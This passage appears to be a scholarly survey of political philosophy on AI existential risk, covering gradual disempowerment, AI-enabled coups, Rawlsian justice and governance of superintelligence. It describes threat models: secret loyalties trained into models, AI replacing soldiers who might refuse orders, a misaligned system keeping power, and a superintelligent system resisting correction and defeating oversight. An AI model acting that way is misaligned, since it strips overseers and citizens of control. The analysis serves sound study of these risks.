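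Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society's resilience starts at 100 and AI-related harms remove 5 points a year. If people did nothing, its resilience would be gone in twenty years. If they instead repaired a tenth of the accumulated damage each year, through measures such as new laws and better security, the damage would level off at 50, where a year's repairs equal a year's harm. But if the harms then weakened the courts, newspapers and agencies that do the repairing, so that they fixed only 4% of the damage each year, the remaining 50 points of resilience would disappear in about 27 years. Well before then, the society could collapse from a shock it would once have absorbed.

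Much therefore depends on whether the harms reduce people's ability to repair them. Kasirzadeh assumes that they do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice people organise, strike, sue and vote against technologies they dislike, often before the worst effects arrive. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries but says very little about who would resist or why they would lose. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would make everything safe, either. People's expectations about AI could themselves cause a serious conflict, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

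The step from collapse to permanent collapse is weaker still, since humanity has recovered from the fall of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the world would be unable to recover, and most economies were growing again within a year or two. Kasirzadeh mentions a more modest reading, in which the risk is catastrophic but not existential, and the scenario supports that reading much better.

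### Gradual disempowerment in one democracy

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because they depend on them. A government that treats its citizens badly enough loses tax revenue, soldiers and the everyday cooperation it needs to function, and a firm loses workers and customers. This pressure to treat people well weakens as AI supplies the labour and the revenue, even if there is no collapse and no AI system ever tries to take power.

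*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority that could hand over control in a single decision. But humanity could lose control without anyone intending it, through many local decisions to delegate, most of them sensible for whoever makes them.

For one democratic state, the sequence might run as follows.

| Step | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Firms and ministries give AI systems work that people used to do | Observable |
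| 2. Officials deal with citizens through automated systems, and complaints reach them less easily | Observable in particular cases |
| 3. AI-made writing, images and advice shape what voters believe and want | The material is observable, its effect on politics much less so |
| 4. Wages shrink as a share of income, and the state lives mainly on taxes on AI companies | Conjecture |
| 5. The army, police and civil service need few people, so strikes and refusals lose their force | Conjecture |
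| 6. Elections continue, but a government loses little by ignoring voters | Conjecture, with some support from oil states |
| 7. Citizens can't reverse any of this, and never will be able to | Conjecture |

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) illustrates the second step with Robodebt, an Australian scheme. It compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with an average calculated from their annual tax records, and sent them a debt notice if the two didn't match. Recipients then had to prove that they owed nothing. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that the system filtered out so many complaints that ministers could continue a disastrous policy long after a manual bureaucracy would have broken down.

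Automation made the injustice of Robodebt larger and harder to contest. But the calculation was simple averaging, which needs no AI, and complaints still reached a tribunal. Its members found as early as 2017 that debts calculated this way had no legal basis, but the government continued the scheme. A court case eventually helped to end it, and a Royal Commission investigated it. Robodebt is therefore good evidence for the second step and some evidence against the seventh.

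*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how individuals use chatbots, examines *situational disempowerment*, in which relying on a chatbot leads someone to distorted beliefs or to choices that don't reflect their own values. The study distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests a link. If people who rely on AI in this way still produce more than people working without it, competition will favour them, and more and more important work will stop reflecting anyone's values.

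Taxes are the easiest part of the sequence to watch. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes still bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, much of it from wages, so the government has a strong interest in keeping people healthy, educated and employed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI revenue to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its citizens' work. The paper says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia spends heavily on its citizens but gives them very little say in government. That makes the comparison more worrying, because citizens might live comfortably for a long time without noticing that they had lost the power to object.

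Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. But its government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and staff the state, so it has never faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. No other country has either, so historical evidence can't support the argument much beyond the sixth step.

### The main objections

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who also works on how people could use AI to seize power, makes a detailed case against this argument. He accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and if they earned a lot, the state could tax their earnings and distribute the money to people. He adds that people with money would still decide which films, news and ideas succeed.

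Kulveit had criticised this kind of answer some months earlier in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. In earlier conversations about the argument, Kulveit had found that defenders of each institution tend to rely on another one. Economists say that the state will redistribute, political scientists say that democratic culture will keep the state honest, and so on, although all of these institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time. Property, for example, is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it. A worker who loses their savings can go back to work, whereas someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state payment has nothing to fall back on if that income stops. People would therefore depend more on the state just as its need for them declined. Davidson's point still holds for those who own a lot and have friends in government, but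 most people own very little.

Davidson's more serious objection is that the argument doesn't show how everyone could lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, a few dozen people at the top of the leading companies and governments would still be in charge. Honest, superhuman advisers would warn these leaders of what was coming, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A critic in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* also found the argument about concentration of power more robust.

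Kulveit doubts that the people at the top would keep real power, because government AI would probably serve the institution rather than the person who nominally heads it. Britain, for example, still does a great deal in the name of a king who decides almost none of it. The example is weaker than it looks, because English kings fought to keep their power and lost it through a civil war, an execution and a revolution. Davidson found one scenario more convincing than expected. In a world with around twenty frontier companies and several rival blocs, people who hand over more control to AI gradually adopt beliefs that excuse doing so. They also get ahead of more cautious people, whose share of power shrinks.

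Davidson is probably right that a small elite is the more likely outcome. For a political theorist, this hardly weakens the case, because permanent rule by a few dozen people whom nobody can remove would be among the worst constitutions anyone has described.

Davidson also objects that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, with more evidence and better AI, so most of the work can wait. This would be a good reason to wait if people's ability to respond stayed the same. Kulveit thinks it would not, because by the time superhuman AI arrives, weaker systems will already have changed the companies and governments that decide whose wishes that AI follows. The paper on token taxes similarly argues that governments should adopt the tax before they lose the incentive to. Acting early seems right for measures that depend on citizens' present bargaining power, such as a tax or a constitutional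 limit, but detailed rules for an economy without wages can wait.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, observes that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a real safeguard and the simplest objection to the argument for gradual disempowerment, so Kulveit and colleagues need to explain how the safeguard would fail. A government might keep elections while controlling what voters hear and who can stand, as many already do. But in those countries people usually lost their freedoms to a ruler who wanted to take them, and the argument is supposed to work without such a ruler.

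*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) challenges the argument by denying that democracies control economic power even now. It argues that great inequality is part of how democratic states normally work, and that it is delusional to expect them to restrain AI companies. If so, citizens have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume. But the paper's claim that democratic oversight does nothing to reverse the inequality markets produce is too strong. Taxes and benefits reduce income inequality considerably in most rich democracies, and voters have often defended them.

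### Seizing power without cooperation

Kulveit concedes that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first, and adds that such disempowerment makes a coup more likely. Davidson and colleagues examine that danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders, and enough people to keep the electricity and the hospitals running, and all of them can refuse. In December 2024, when South Korea's president declared martial law, many soldiers carried out their orders slowly or half-heartedly, and legislators got into parliament and voted it down within hours.

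AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them alone. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which the army and ministries might then buy without knowing about it. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's, and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons on a scale no conspiracy has ever managed.

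Aristotle observed in the *Politics* that as Greek cities came to rely on infantry instead of cavalry, more people gained a share in government. In a 1741 essay, David Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few when the many are always stronger, and answered that governments rest on opinion. He argued that a tyrant might drive harmless subjects like animals, but had to persuade his own guards. Machine guards would need no persuading, so this limit on tyranny would no longer hold.

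A theorist can study most of these risks without forecasting superintelligence. These risks raise questions about offices and powers, such as who may command automated forces, whether a military system must refuse an unlawful order, and who may inspect what a company has trained into its models. The questions would be worth answering even for systems only somewhat better than today's, and they fall well inside Lazar's technological horizon.

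An ordinary coup isn't an existential catastrophe, because the regime can still fall when the dictator dies, the generals fall out, or a foreign enemy defeats it. For the loss to be permanent, AI would also have to solve the problems of succession and betrayal, and the regime would have to outlast or absorb its foreign rivals. AI might solve the problems of succession and betrayal, since it could be built to obey the dictator's heir. Whether one regime could dominate the whole world is much more speculative. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who takes over a country with AI has to trust it with a great deal of power and can't easily have people supervise it at the same time, so a misaligned system could keep control for itself.

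### Current AI as a risk factor

The attempt to connect present harms with existential risk predates both of these arguments. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even though it may not be an existential risk itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

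Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how AI that already existed in 2022 was changing relations between states, companies and citizens. An AI race between the United States and China could discourage cooperation on other dangers. Companies can resist regulation, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted Australian news outlets on its site because Australia wanted platforms to pay for news. Surveillance gives governments more power over individuals. They conclude that some paths from AI to existential catastrophe don't require human-level AI.

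This claim is more modest than Kasirzadeh's and easier to defend, because a present harm only has to make a catastrophe from another source a little more likely, not grow into one itself. But the claim can be true and hardly matter. Suppose rivalry over AI raises the chance of a large nuclear war this century from 5% to 6%, and that one such war in fifty would lead to extinction. The rivalry then adds 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000, to the risk of extinction. Someone might well think this worth preventing, but they would need to defend the estimate, and most of their reason for avoiding the war would be the death and destruction it would cause even if humanity survived.

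Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't make such estimates, and they acknowledge leaving out most of AI's benefits. An AI system that detects new pathogens early would lower the risk, so we can't tell from their paper whether AI as a whole raises it. They do show that there are paths worth studying, which was useful when the two fields rarely read each other's work.

### Where the overlap ends

Kasirzadeh concludes that separating social from existential risks is "epistemically unsound". This is largely correct for accumulative risk, gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups. A theorist who studies labour, taxation, surveillance or civilian control of the army can use the same methods to examine how changes in these areas could lead to an existential loss, and only the last steps of the argument are speculative.

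A sudden loss of control to a misaligned system, by contrast, could happen in a country with full employment, honest elections and excellent welfare offices, if one company trained a system that it could not contain. Good institutions would help beforehand, because a government that citizens trust and companies obey is better able to regulate a laboratory. But repairing those institutions might not teach a theorist what evidence of safety to demand, or when to order a company to stop. Kasirzadeh partly accepts this, and proposes central, international oversight of advanced AI for decisive risks and a network of bodies that share information about different sectors for accumulative ones. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks is unsound.

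Kasirzadeh notes in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications. If "existential" covered harms such as biased policing and misleading adverts, a survey's 5% chance of an existential catastrophe would be meaningless, and every campaign could claim that humanity's survival depended on it. Biased policing deserves attention for the harm it does to the people it affects, even if it doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

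*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. Robodebt meets neither condition, since it deprived some Australians of influence only over their own cases, and courts and a Royal Commission could still correct it. A dictatorship that used AI to control one country would take influence from everyone in it, but rebellion, foreign pressure or the ruler's death might restore that influence.

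Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, so the second part of the test will always involve some judgment. But theorists can examine the means of recovery by asking whether a court could still order a ministry to switch off its AI system, whether enough trained staff remain to do the work without it, and whether an opposition party that promised to switch it off could win an election and keep its promise.

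## What existential risk does to theories of justice and authority

Anyone who asks whether an opposition party could still win an election and switch off an AI system assumes that voters should decide such things. Most political theorists would agree without much thought, but if survival depends on good decisions, they have to explain why everyone should have an equal say in them. Some philosophers doubt that Rawls's theory can explain this. Others think that most theories of justice and authority depend on facts about human beings that would no longer be true with advanced AI.

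### Rawls on future generations

In Rawls's original position, imaginary parties choose principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents or religion. Rawls argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives every citizen the same basic liberties, including *equal political liberty*, which means one vote each and an equal right to stand for office. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst off.

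The parties in Rawls's original position all belong to the same generation but don't know which one. They could agree to leave nothing to their successors, since their decision can't change whether their predecessors saved. In his later work Rawls avoided this by having the parties choose a principle they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Under this *just savings principle*, each generation must pass on enough for just institutions to survive. Once those institutions are secure, it may stop adding to what it inherited.

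Rawls seems to have expected life to keep improving. He did not discuss a generation that might have no successors.

### Would the parties insist on democracy?

Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, extend this reasoning to survival and reach a conclusion that Rawls would have disliked:

1. The parties would be greatly concerned to reduce existential risk.
2. Democracies suffer from voter ignorance, voter irrationality and short-termism, so it is doubtful that they always reduce this risk as well as any other system could.
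3. Some liberal but non-democratic system might do better, and nobody knows which.
4. The parties therefore have some reason not to require democracy, and to let societies experiment.

The parties care about survival because, in Rawls's view, people's most basic interests are to develop a sense of justice and to pursue their own idea of a good life. Extinction or endless oppression would end both. Rawls also puts citizens' basic needs ahead of the basic liberties, since liberties are no use to people who lack the means to exercise them.

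The savings rule supports this premise less well than one might expect. The parties belong to a generation that exists, so they know that no earlier generation gambled with extinction and lost. Suppose people in the 2030s build a superintelligence that has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and it happens to go well. Their grandchildren would inherit the wealth without having run the risk, and might be glad that nobody was more careful. They would have more reason to complain if their grandparents had left them stocks of dangerous pathogens, or an AI system that nobody could control. The better objection to the gamble is that the parties might belong to the generation that has to live through it. Porter and Gibbons also make this objection, which rests mainly on the interests of living people, as does Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

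The premise about democracy relies on research into how people vote. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter has little reason to study policy or give up a comforting belief, especially if their friends would resent it. Politicians gain from benefits that voters notice before the next election, and lose little by leaving the burdens to people who can't vote yet. The parties in Rawls's original position may use these facts because he allows them any general information that is well established and uncontroversial. By that standard they also know about nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But Porter and Gibbons list misaligned AI among the matters still debated, so their argument doesn't depend on it.

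They compare choosing a political system to betting on several races after seeing only one horse, which has three legs in casts. The other horses may be in even worse shape, but it would be odd to feel sure that this one will win every race. The alternatives they would permit include *epistocracy*, which gives more power to the better informed, and legislatures of ordinary people chosen by lot. They would keep the rest of Rawls's requirements, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, so no existing dictatorship would qualify.

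Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know which political system would reduce existential risk most, and they allow that it could be democracy. They claim only to have found a significant reason against requiring democracy, which other reasons could outweigh. They don't assess what they regard as Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty, which concerns citizens' self-respect.

Epistemic democrats, who defend democracy by the quality of its decisions, reply that a crowd can be wiser than its members. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 101 people independently has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority will choose it about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always will. But if each person's chance is only 45%, a majority of the 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong. Porter and Gibbons think most voters probably have a less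 than 50% chance of being right on many important questions, including existential risk, and that policies to reduce this risk rarely appear on the ballot. Voters can save effort by following a better-informed party or newspaper, but finding a reliable one takes the same kind of effort.

Democracies are also richer than other states and less prone to famine. Porter and Gibbons answer that democracies' liberal institutions may be the reason, and that most of today's non-democracies are authoritarian. Outperforming those states doesn't show that democracy would outperform a liberal system without equal votes. But epistocracy has its own problem when applied to AI, because someone has to identify the people who know more. AI researchers disagree enormously about the danger, and a country couldn't decide which of them to put in charge by testing their knowledge of computer science.

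Other critics would keep democracy but reform it, perhaps by protecting future generations in the constitution. Porter and Gibbons doubt that this would be enough, because voters who cared more about the future could be just as badly informed about it. They add that most democracies do next to nothing about existential risk, even though their constitutions differ widely. They think chambers chosen by lot are among the most promising reforms, since the members would have time to deliberate and experts to advise them. But they suspect that a chamber that screened out the least competent people might do better.

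The recommendation to experiment is harder to follow than it sounds. Porter and Gibbons accept that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system coped best. But extinction would also hit every country at once. If one country adopted epistocracy and its neighbour kept equal votes, both would survive or neither would, so comparing them would teach us nothing. Researchers could only measure substitutes, such as how much each country spends on preparing for pandemics. That might be worth doing, but a mistake in a laboratory in the higher-scoring country could still cause the catastrophe.

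The argument also proves too much. Freedom of speech probably does not *always* keep existential risk as low as possible, since somebody might publish instructions for making a pathogen. Porter and Gibbons accept that other liberties could face the same challenge. But if a reason against a liberty is this easy to find, what matters is how much it weighs, and they leave that open.

Rawls set a higher bar for unequal liberties, which have to benefit the people who get less and be acceptable to them in return for better protection of their other liberties. A doubt about democracy doesn't show that anyone would gain by giving up a vote. Giving up votes might even increase the risk of permanent oppression, which Porter and Gibbons themselves count as an existential catastrophe, and voters don't need to understand decision theory to resist that. Porter and Gibbons could answer that permitting experiments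 forces nobody to give up a vote, and that each proposal would have to pass Rawls's test. This is fair, but it barely changes the case for requiring democracy.

### Judging institutions by their long-term effects

A broader change would be to assess every institution partly by its effects on the distant future. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, call this institutional longtermism, the view that people evaluating institutions should often give significant weight to their expected effects in the very long term. Schmidt and Barrett mostly have in mind the weaker version of this view, in which the distant future is one of several considerations rather than the most important one.

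They think longtermism about institutions may be easier to defend than longtermism about individual choices. States have far more power than any donor, and the United States budgeted about $6 trillion in federal spending for 2022. Good institutions help with almost any large danger, such as a pandemic or a war. Institutions also tend to last, as the US Constitution has, and AI surveillance might one day make bad ones last much longer.

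Some moral objections to longtermism also lose force when it is applied to governments. A single person's effort may make no difference, but people set up governments partly to do what individuals can't do alone. It seems wrong to ask someone to neglect their family for the sake of people in the distant future, but legislators ought to set their own families' interests aside when they make law. An individual longtermist may also have to prefer tiny chances of enormous benefits to smaller benefits that are certain. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives saves a thousand lives in expectation, so by that measure it is better than saving a hundred for certain. Many people find this fanatical. Governments can often avoid the problem because they have a much better chance of succeeding.

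These advantages shrink once individuals have to act. A government may have a good chance of reducing a risk, but a voter who campaigns for a policy to reduce it has only a small chance of persuading the government. Taxpayers also fund the policy, so a demanding institution still makes demands on people. Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge this worry but don't resolve it.

Schmidt and Barrett distinguish two forms of institutional longtermism by how far ahead they look. *Full longtermism* counts people millions or billions of years away, while *medium longtermism* mainly considers the next few thousand years. Giving extinction its full weight arguably requires assuming the time of perils that Thorstad disputes. Medium longtermism can instead rest on making life better for people who will exist anyway, which makes it easier to defend but also less concerned with extinction.

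Longtermists often argue that when the stakes are high enough, good consequences outweigh almost everything else. If they are right, political philosophers have little left to do but estimate consequences. Schmidt and Barrett instead ask how far institutional longtermism conflicts with five values political philosophers care about.

| Value | Apparent conflict | What may reduce it |
|---|---|---|
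| Justice | People owe justice to someone in particular, not to people who may never exist | Many catastrophes would also be unjust to people alive now, and just institutions may be better at correcting their mistakes |
| Equality | Over centuries, economic growth may matter more than how a society shares its income | Rich elites may find it harder to capture the government of a more equal society |
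| Freedom | Preventing a disaster might require mass surveillance | Future people's freedom counts too, and free societies are less likely to fix mistaken values permanently |
| Legitimacy | Citizens may never have agreed to long-term priorities | Threats to the future often threaten citizens as well |
| Democracy | Elections favour the near future | Future people have no vote, and democracies seem to serve them better than autocracies do |

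Extinction is a difficult subject for theories of justice because, although whoever caused it would wrong the people it killed, it is hard to say who suffers an injustice when later generations never exist. One solution is a general duty to promote justice, owed to nobody in particular, but Schmidt and Barrett show that this has strange implications. If the duty is to reduce injustice, extinction would fulfil it perfectly, since nobody would be left to treat unjustly. If it is to increase the amount of justice, a just country might have to raise its birth rate. Until someone solves this problem, theorists of justice can easily condemn killing billions of people but will struggle to explain why killing everyone would be so much worse than killing almost everyone.

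Legitimacy is harder still because it concerns who has the right to rule, and most theorists deny that a government can earn that right simply by doing enough good. Tyler John, a philosopher, argues that present governments also rule future people and need to justify themselves to them. Ludvig Beckman, a political theorist, replies that present governments don't rule future people, because future people can repeal today's laws. That reply works for most laws, but nobody could repeal a permanent loss of control to AI. People born afterwards would live under a decision they had no part in and couldn't change, which looks very much like being ruled by the dead. Beckman's reply therefore fails for existential risks that leave survivors, and this objection doesn't depend on any view about the value of future births.

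Schmidt and Barrett are more optimistic about democracy than Porter and Gibbons are. They know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments serve later generations, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Rich countries are more often democratic and can better afford to plan ahead, so the correlation doesn't show that democracy is the cause. It still counts against the view that elections make democracies unusually short-sighted. Schmidt and Barrett also suggest that nobody, including experts, may be very good at long-term problems, in which case a large and varied public could have more to offer than a small group of specialists.

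### What extinction adds to a claim of injustice

Philosophers who write about climate justice rarely mention extinction, although climate activists often do. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, traces this to the limits on warming that the philosophers defend. On one common view, for example, warming must not be great enough to prolong global poverty. Humanity would be in no danger of extinction if warming stayed within this limit, so philosophers could turn to the question of who should pay for meeting it.

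That is *ideal theory*, which works out people's duties assuming that everyone will do their part. But governments have not done theirs, and the world is likely to exceed even this fairly undemanding limit. McLaughlin therefore tries to fit extinction into *nonideal theory*, which drops the assumption.

The same analysis applies well to AI. A rule that no company may expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent already forbids risking everyone's life, and people can defend the rule without mentioning extinction. Extinction would matter to a theory with this rule only if it made the wrong worse or changed what people may do when companies break the rule.

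McLaughlin considers two reasons why extinction might be a greater wrong than the suffering it would bring. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable in itself, because of capacities such as rational thought and the appreciation of music, so each generation has a reason to keep it going. McLaughlin doubts that this adds much to the duty to prevent the suffering, and worries that such lists of capacities reflect one culture's idea of what matters. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from the interests of the living. He thinks people would stop finding much of what they do worthwhile if they learned that nobody would be born after them. This puts the harm in the present, where a theory of justice can deal with it more easily. But many young people who fear that climate change has doomed humanity seem to be angry and afraid, not apathetic.

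McLaughlin finds more promise in the idea that the scale of the danger affects how far protesters may go. Andreas Malm uses this idea to defend sabotaging fossil-fuel infrastructure. The language of such writers is often more extreme than their proposals. One of Malm's main examples is letting down the tyres of SUVs and telling the owners. Serious injustice might justify that much even if humanity were in no danger. Rawls expected protesters to break the law openly and peacefully, and to accept punishment, only in a society that is already nearly just. The risk of extinction therefore matters mainly when people want to justify something more drastic, and then it can seem to justify anything.

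The problem would be worse with AI because people disagree so much about the size of the risk. Activists who destroyed a data centre because they believed Christiano's 20% estimate would be acting for everyone based on one contested figure, which is much the same as what they accuse the AI companies of doing.

### When people are no longer roughly equal

So far these theorists have mostly considered human beings under human governments. In his 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar argues that existing moral and political theories assume that everyone who counts as a moral person has roughly similar abilities, and that people need one another and can harm one another. Transformative AI could end these conditions, either by creating artificial persons or by giving some humans vastly greater powers than others.

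The assumption that people are roughly equal in power is an old one. Thomas Hobbes thought people needed a common authority partly because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. In 1751, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we ought to treat them gently but would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. If AI systems, or the few people who controlled them, became that much stronger than everyone else, most of humanity would be in the position of Hume's creatures.

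Artificial persons would raise further problems because, as Lazar notes, software agents could copy, divide and merge themselves. Suppose an AI agent has a vote and makes a million copies of itself before an election. If every copy can vote, the agent could decide who governs. If only the original can vote, the state treats identical minds unequally. And if the copies later merge, it is unclear whether the resulting agent is bound by the promises each of them made.

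Lazar's claim applies more to some theories of justice than to others. Newborn babies can't threaten or bargain with anyone, yet most philosophers think justice protects them. A philosopher who bases rights on people's interests could say the same of everyone in a world of superhuman machines. Rawls's theory is in between. He borrowed Hume's account of when questions of justice arise, but designed the original position so that nobody could use superior strength to get better terms. Rough equality does more to explain why the strong respect other people's rights, and how the weak can make them do so, than why people have those rights. Transformative AI would therefore make justice much harder to enforce, even where the arguments for it still held. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same loss of power in their argument about gradual disempowerment.

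### Authority that nobody can follow

Theories of authority also assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Rost (2026) calls this *cognitive comparability* in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Legislators usually know less about inflation than a central bank does, but they can see whether it has missed its target, question its leaders and appoint new ones.

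To find out what happens without this similarity, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with one limited job, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. The system tries to do the job faithfully, and human institutions may suspend or abolish it and must renew its mandate from time to time. Rost judges this arrangement by six standards:

| Standard | Main difficulty | What would be needed |
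|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't follow the system's reasons | New theory |
| Non-domination | It has power that people can't really control | New theory |
| Limited scope | Its success tempts governments to give it more work | Better institutional design |
| Resilience | Everything depends on a single system | Better institutional design |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge its explanations | Mostly technical progress |
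| Correctability | It might be able to resist correction | Technical progress, perhaps |

The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as *non-domination*. In his view, people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Citizens who had a legal right but no practical way to switch off an AI system with power over them would be in a similar position, however well it treated them.

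Rost also argues that the usual safeguards would fail together. When a central bank is secretive, the legislature can still question and replace its leaders. But the checks on an AI system all depend on its overseers' ability to judge its work, so if the system is far more capable than they are, every check fails at once. This is a good reason not to trust a proposal for governing superintelligence just because it lists many safeguards.

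Critics could say that the result is circular, since Rost applies standards for human governments to something that by definition exceeds human understanding. Rost replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while a secret algorithm that an American court used in sentencing partly failed the one for legitimacy.

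The reply is reasonable, but Rost is too quick to infer that if nobody can follow the reasoning, nobody can check the decision. If the treaty monitor finds a hidden weapons site through a pattern in the data that no analyst can understand, inspectors can still go and look. Public reason concerns the reasons officials give for a decision, and doesn't require them to explain how the idea first came to them. The difficulty is much greater when there is nothing to inspect, as with a choice between higher unemployment now and a safer climate in 2100. Citizens would then also have to trust that the reasons the system gave were its real ones. Rost accepts that the system might have to stay within areas where people can judge the results.

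### Public reason with machines

The final chapter of Risse's book is more hopeful about sharing public reason with machines. *Moral Status and Political Membership* (Risse 2023) describes two ways AI might become part of human life. In the "slow and relatively harmonious" scenario, general AI develops gradually and humans stay in charge. They have to decide what they owe to machines that may be conscious, and whether such machines could be citizens.

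Risse doubts that intelligence and consciousness would be enough to make machines full citizens. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes intelligence, an outward-looking ability to solve problems, from *rationality*, the ability to ask whether one's own motives are good reasons to act. Risse thinks machines should be full members of the political community if they also had rationality and nothing else set humans apart. Machines without rationality might still be citizens of another kind, as some theorists propose for domestic animals, with humans to speak on their behalf.

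In the "fast and radical" scenario, an intelligence explosion produces superintelligent machines, possibly within hours, and people have to hope that the machines will recognise human moral status. Risse says philosophers are "woefully unprepared" for this. If Kant was right that reason requires respect for other rational beings, superintelligences might behave better than humans do. If Hume was right that reason sets no goals, they could be brilliant and care only about making paperclips. They might respect the human brain because it is remarkable, but animals' brains are remarkable too, and that has not made people treat animals well.

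Tegmark has described a dozen possible futures with advanced AI, including one in which humans control an "enslaved god" and another in which machines keep people like animals in a zoo. Risse observes that in none of them do humans and superintelligences share a genuinely political life, and he adds one in which they do. Public reason already has to work among people who disagree about God and history, so it might also accommodate superintelligences that take no side in those disagreements. Superintelligences built on human knowledge would not be entirely alien, and they might choose to take part in a society guided by public reason because they see it as a good place for humans to go on using their own intelligence. Their knowledge would probably discredit some religious doctrines, but others might survive in reformed versions.

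Risse admits that this is speculative. The larger problem is that it depends on conditions that Lazar and Rost expect to disappear. Citizens have a practical reason to look for terms that others can accept when none of them is strong enough to rule alone, and they can find such terms only if they understand one another's reasons. Superintelligent machines would not need our agreement, and we might not understand their reasons. A participant with the authority to tell everyone which religions are false would also bring into politics the question that Rawls wanted to keep out.

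Risse's arrangement could work if the machines already had the goal of treating people fairly, but by then the worst of the danger would be over. An intelligence explosion that took hours would leave no time to give them that goal, so people would have to do it beforehand.

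## Whether governing by extreme threats endangers democracy

If people have to make superintelligent machines safe before building them, someone has to decide what counts as safe and what everyone else must give up for it. Critics of existential risk research worry that a threat to everyone can justify almost any measure, and that the decision will fall to whoever claims to understand the threat best. Political theorists have faced this problem before with nuclear weapons.

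### Dahl on guardianship

Robert Dahl, a leading democratic theorist of the twentieth century, thought it scarcely debatable that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy, as he wrote in a 1953 essay excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016). In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he asked whether a democracy should therefore hand such policy to *guardians*, Plato's rulers with superior knowledge and virtue. If guardianship is right anywhere, it should be right here, because few subjects are as complex and none has such consequences. Dahl still rejected it, and he explains why in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture adapted from the book.

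Guardians would need moral knowledge, because they would have to decide whether a country may threaten a nuclear war to prevent one, whether it should retaliate after its cities have been destroyed, and when it would be better to surrender. Dahl saw no reason to think that nuclear strategists were especially good at answering such questions, and suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

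Their technical record was not reassuring either. The United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, as critics had predicted, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the American centre that was supposed to warn of an attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

Dahl also argued that expertise is not enough to choose between risks. Suppose one strategy carries a 10% risk of a war that kills every American, and another a 40% risk of a war that kills a quarter of them. Both strategies have the same expected number of deaths. This choice comes from Dahl, though the probabilities here are invented. Experts may be able to improve the estimates, but they can't tell a country which gamble to take. Dahl cites psychological experiments in which sophisticated people, like naive ones, reversed their choice between two medical programmes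 when the same outcomes were worded differently.

The remaining question is whether guardians would be virtuous. A democracy that lets ministers or generals decide *delegates* its authority and can take it back. People under guardianship *alienate* their authority, giving it up for good, and can recover it only by revolution. Dahl added that nobody has found a satisfactory way to select guardians or remove bad ones. The well-meaning tyranny that Jonas considered has the same problem, and so, to a lesser extent, does the rule of the better informed that Porter and Gibbons would permit.

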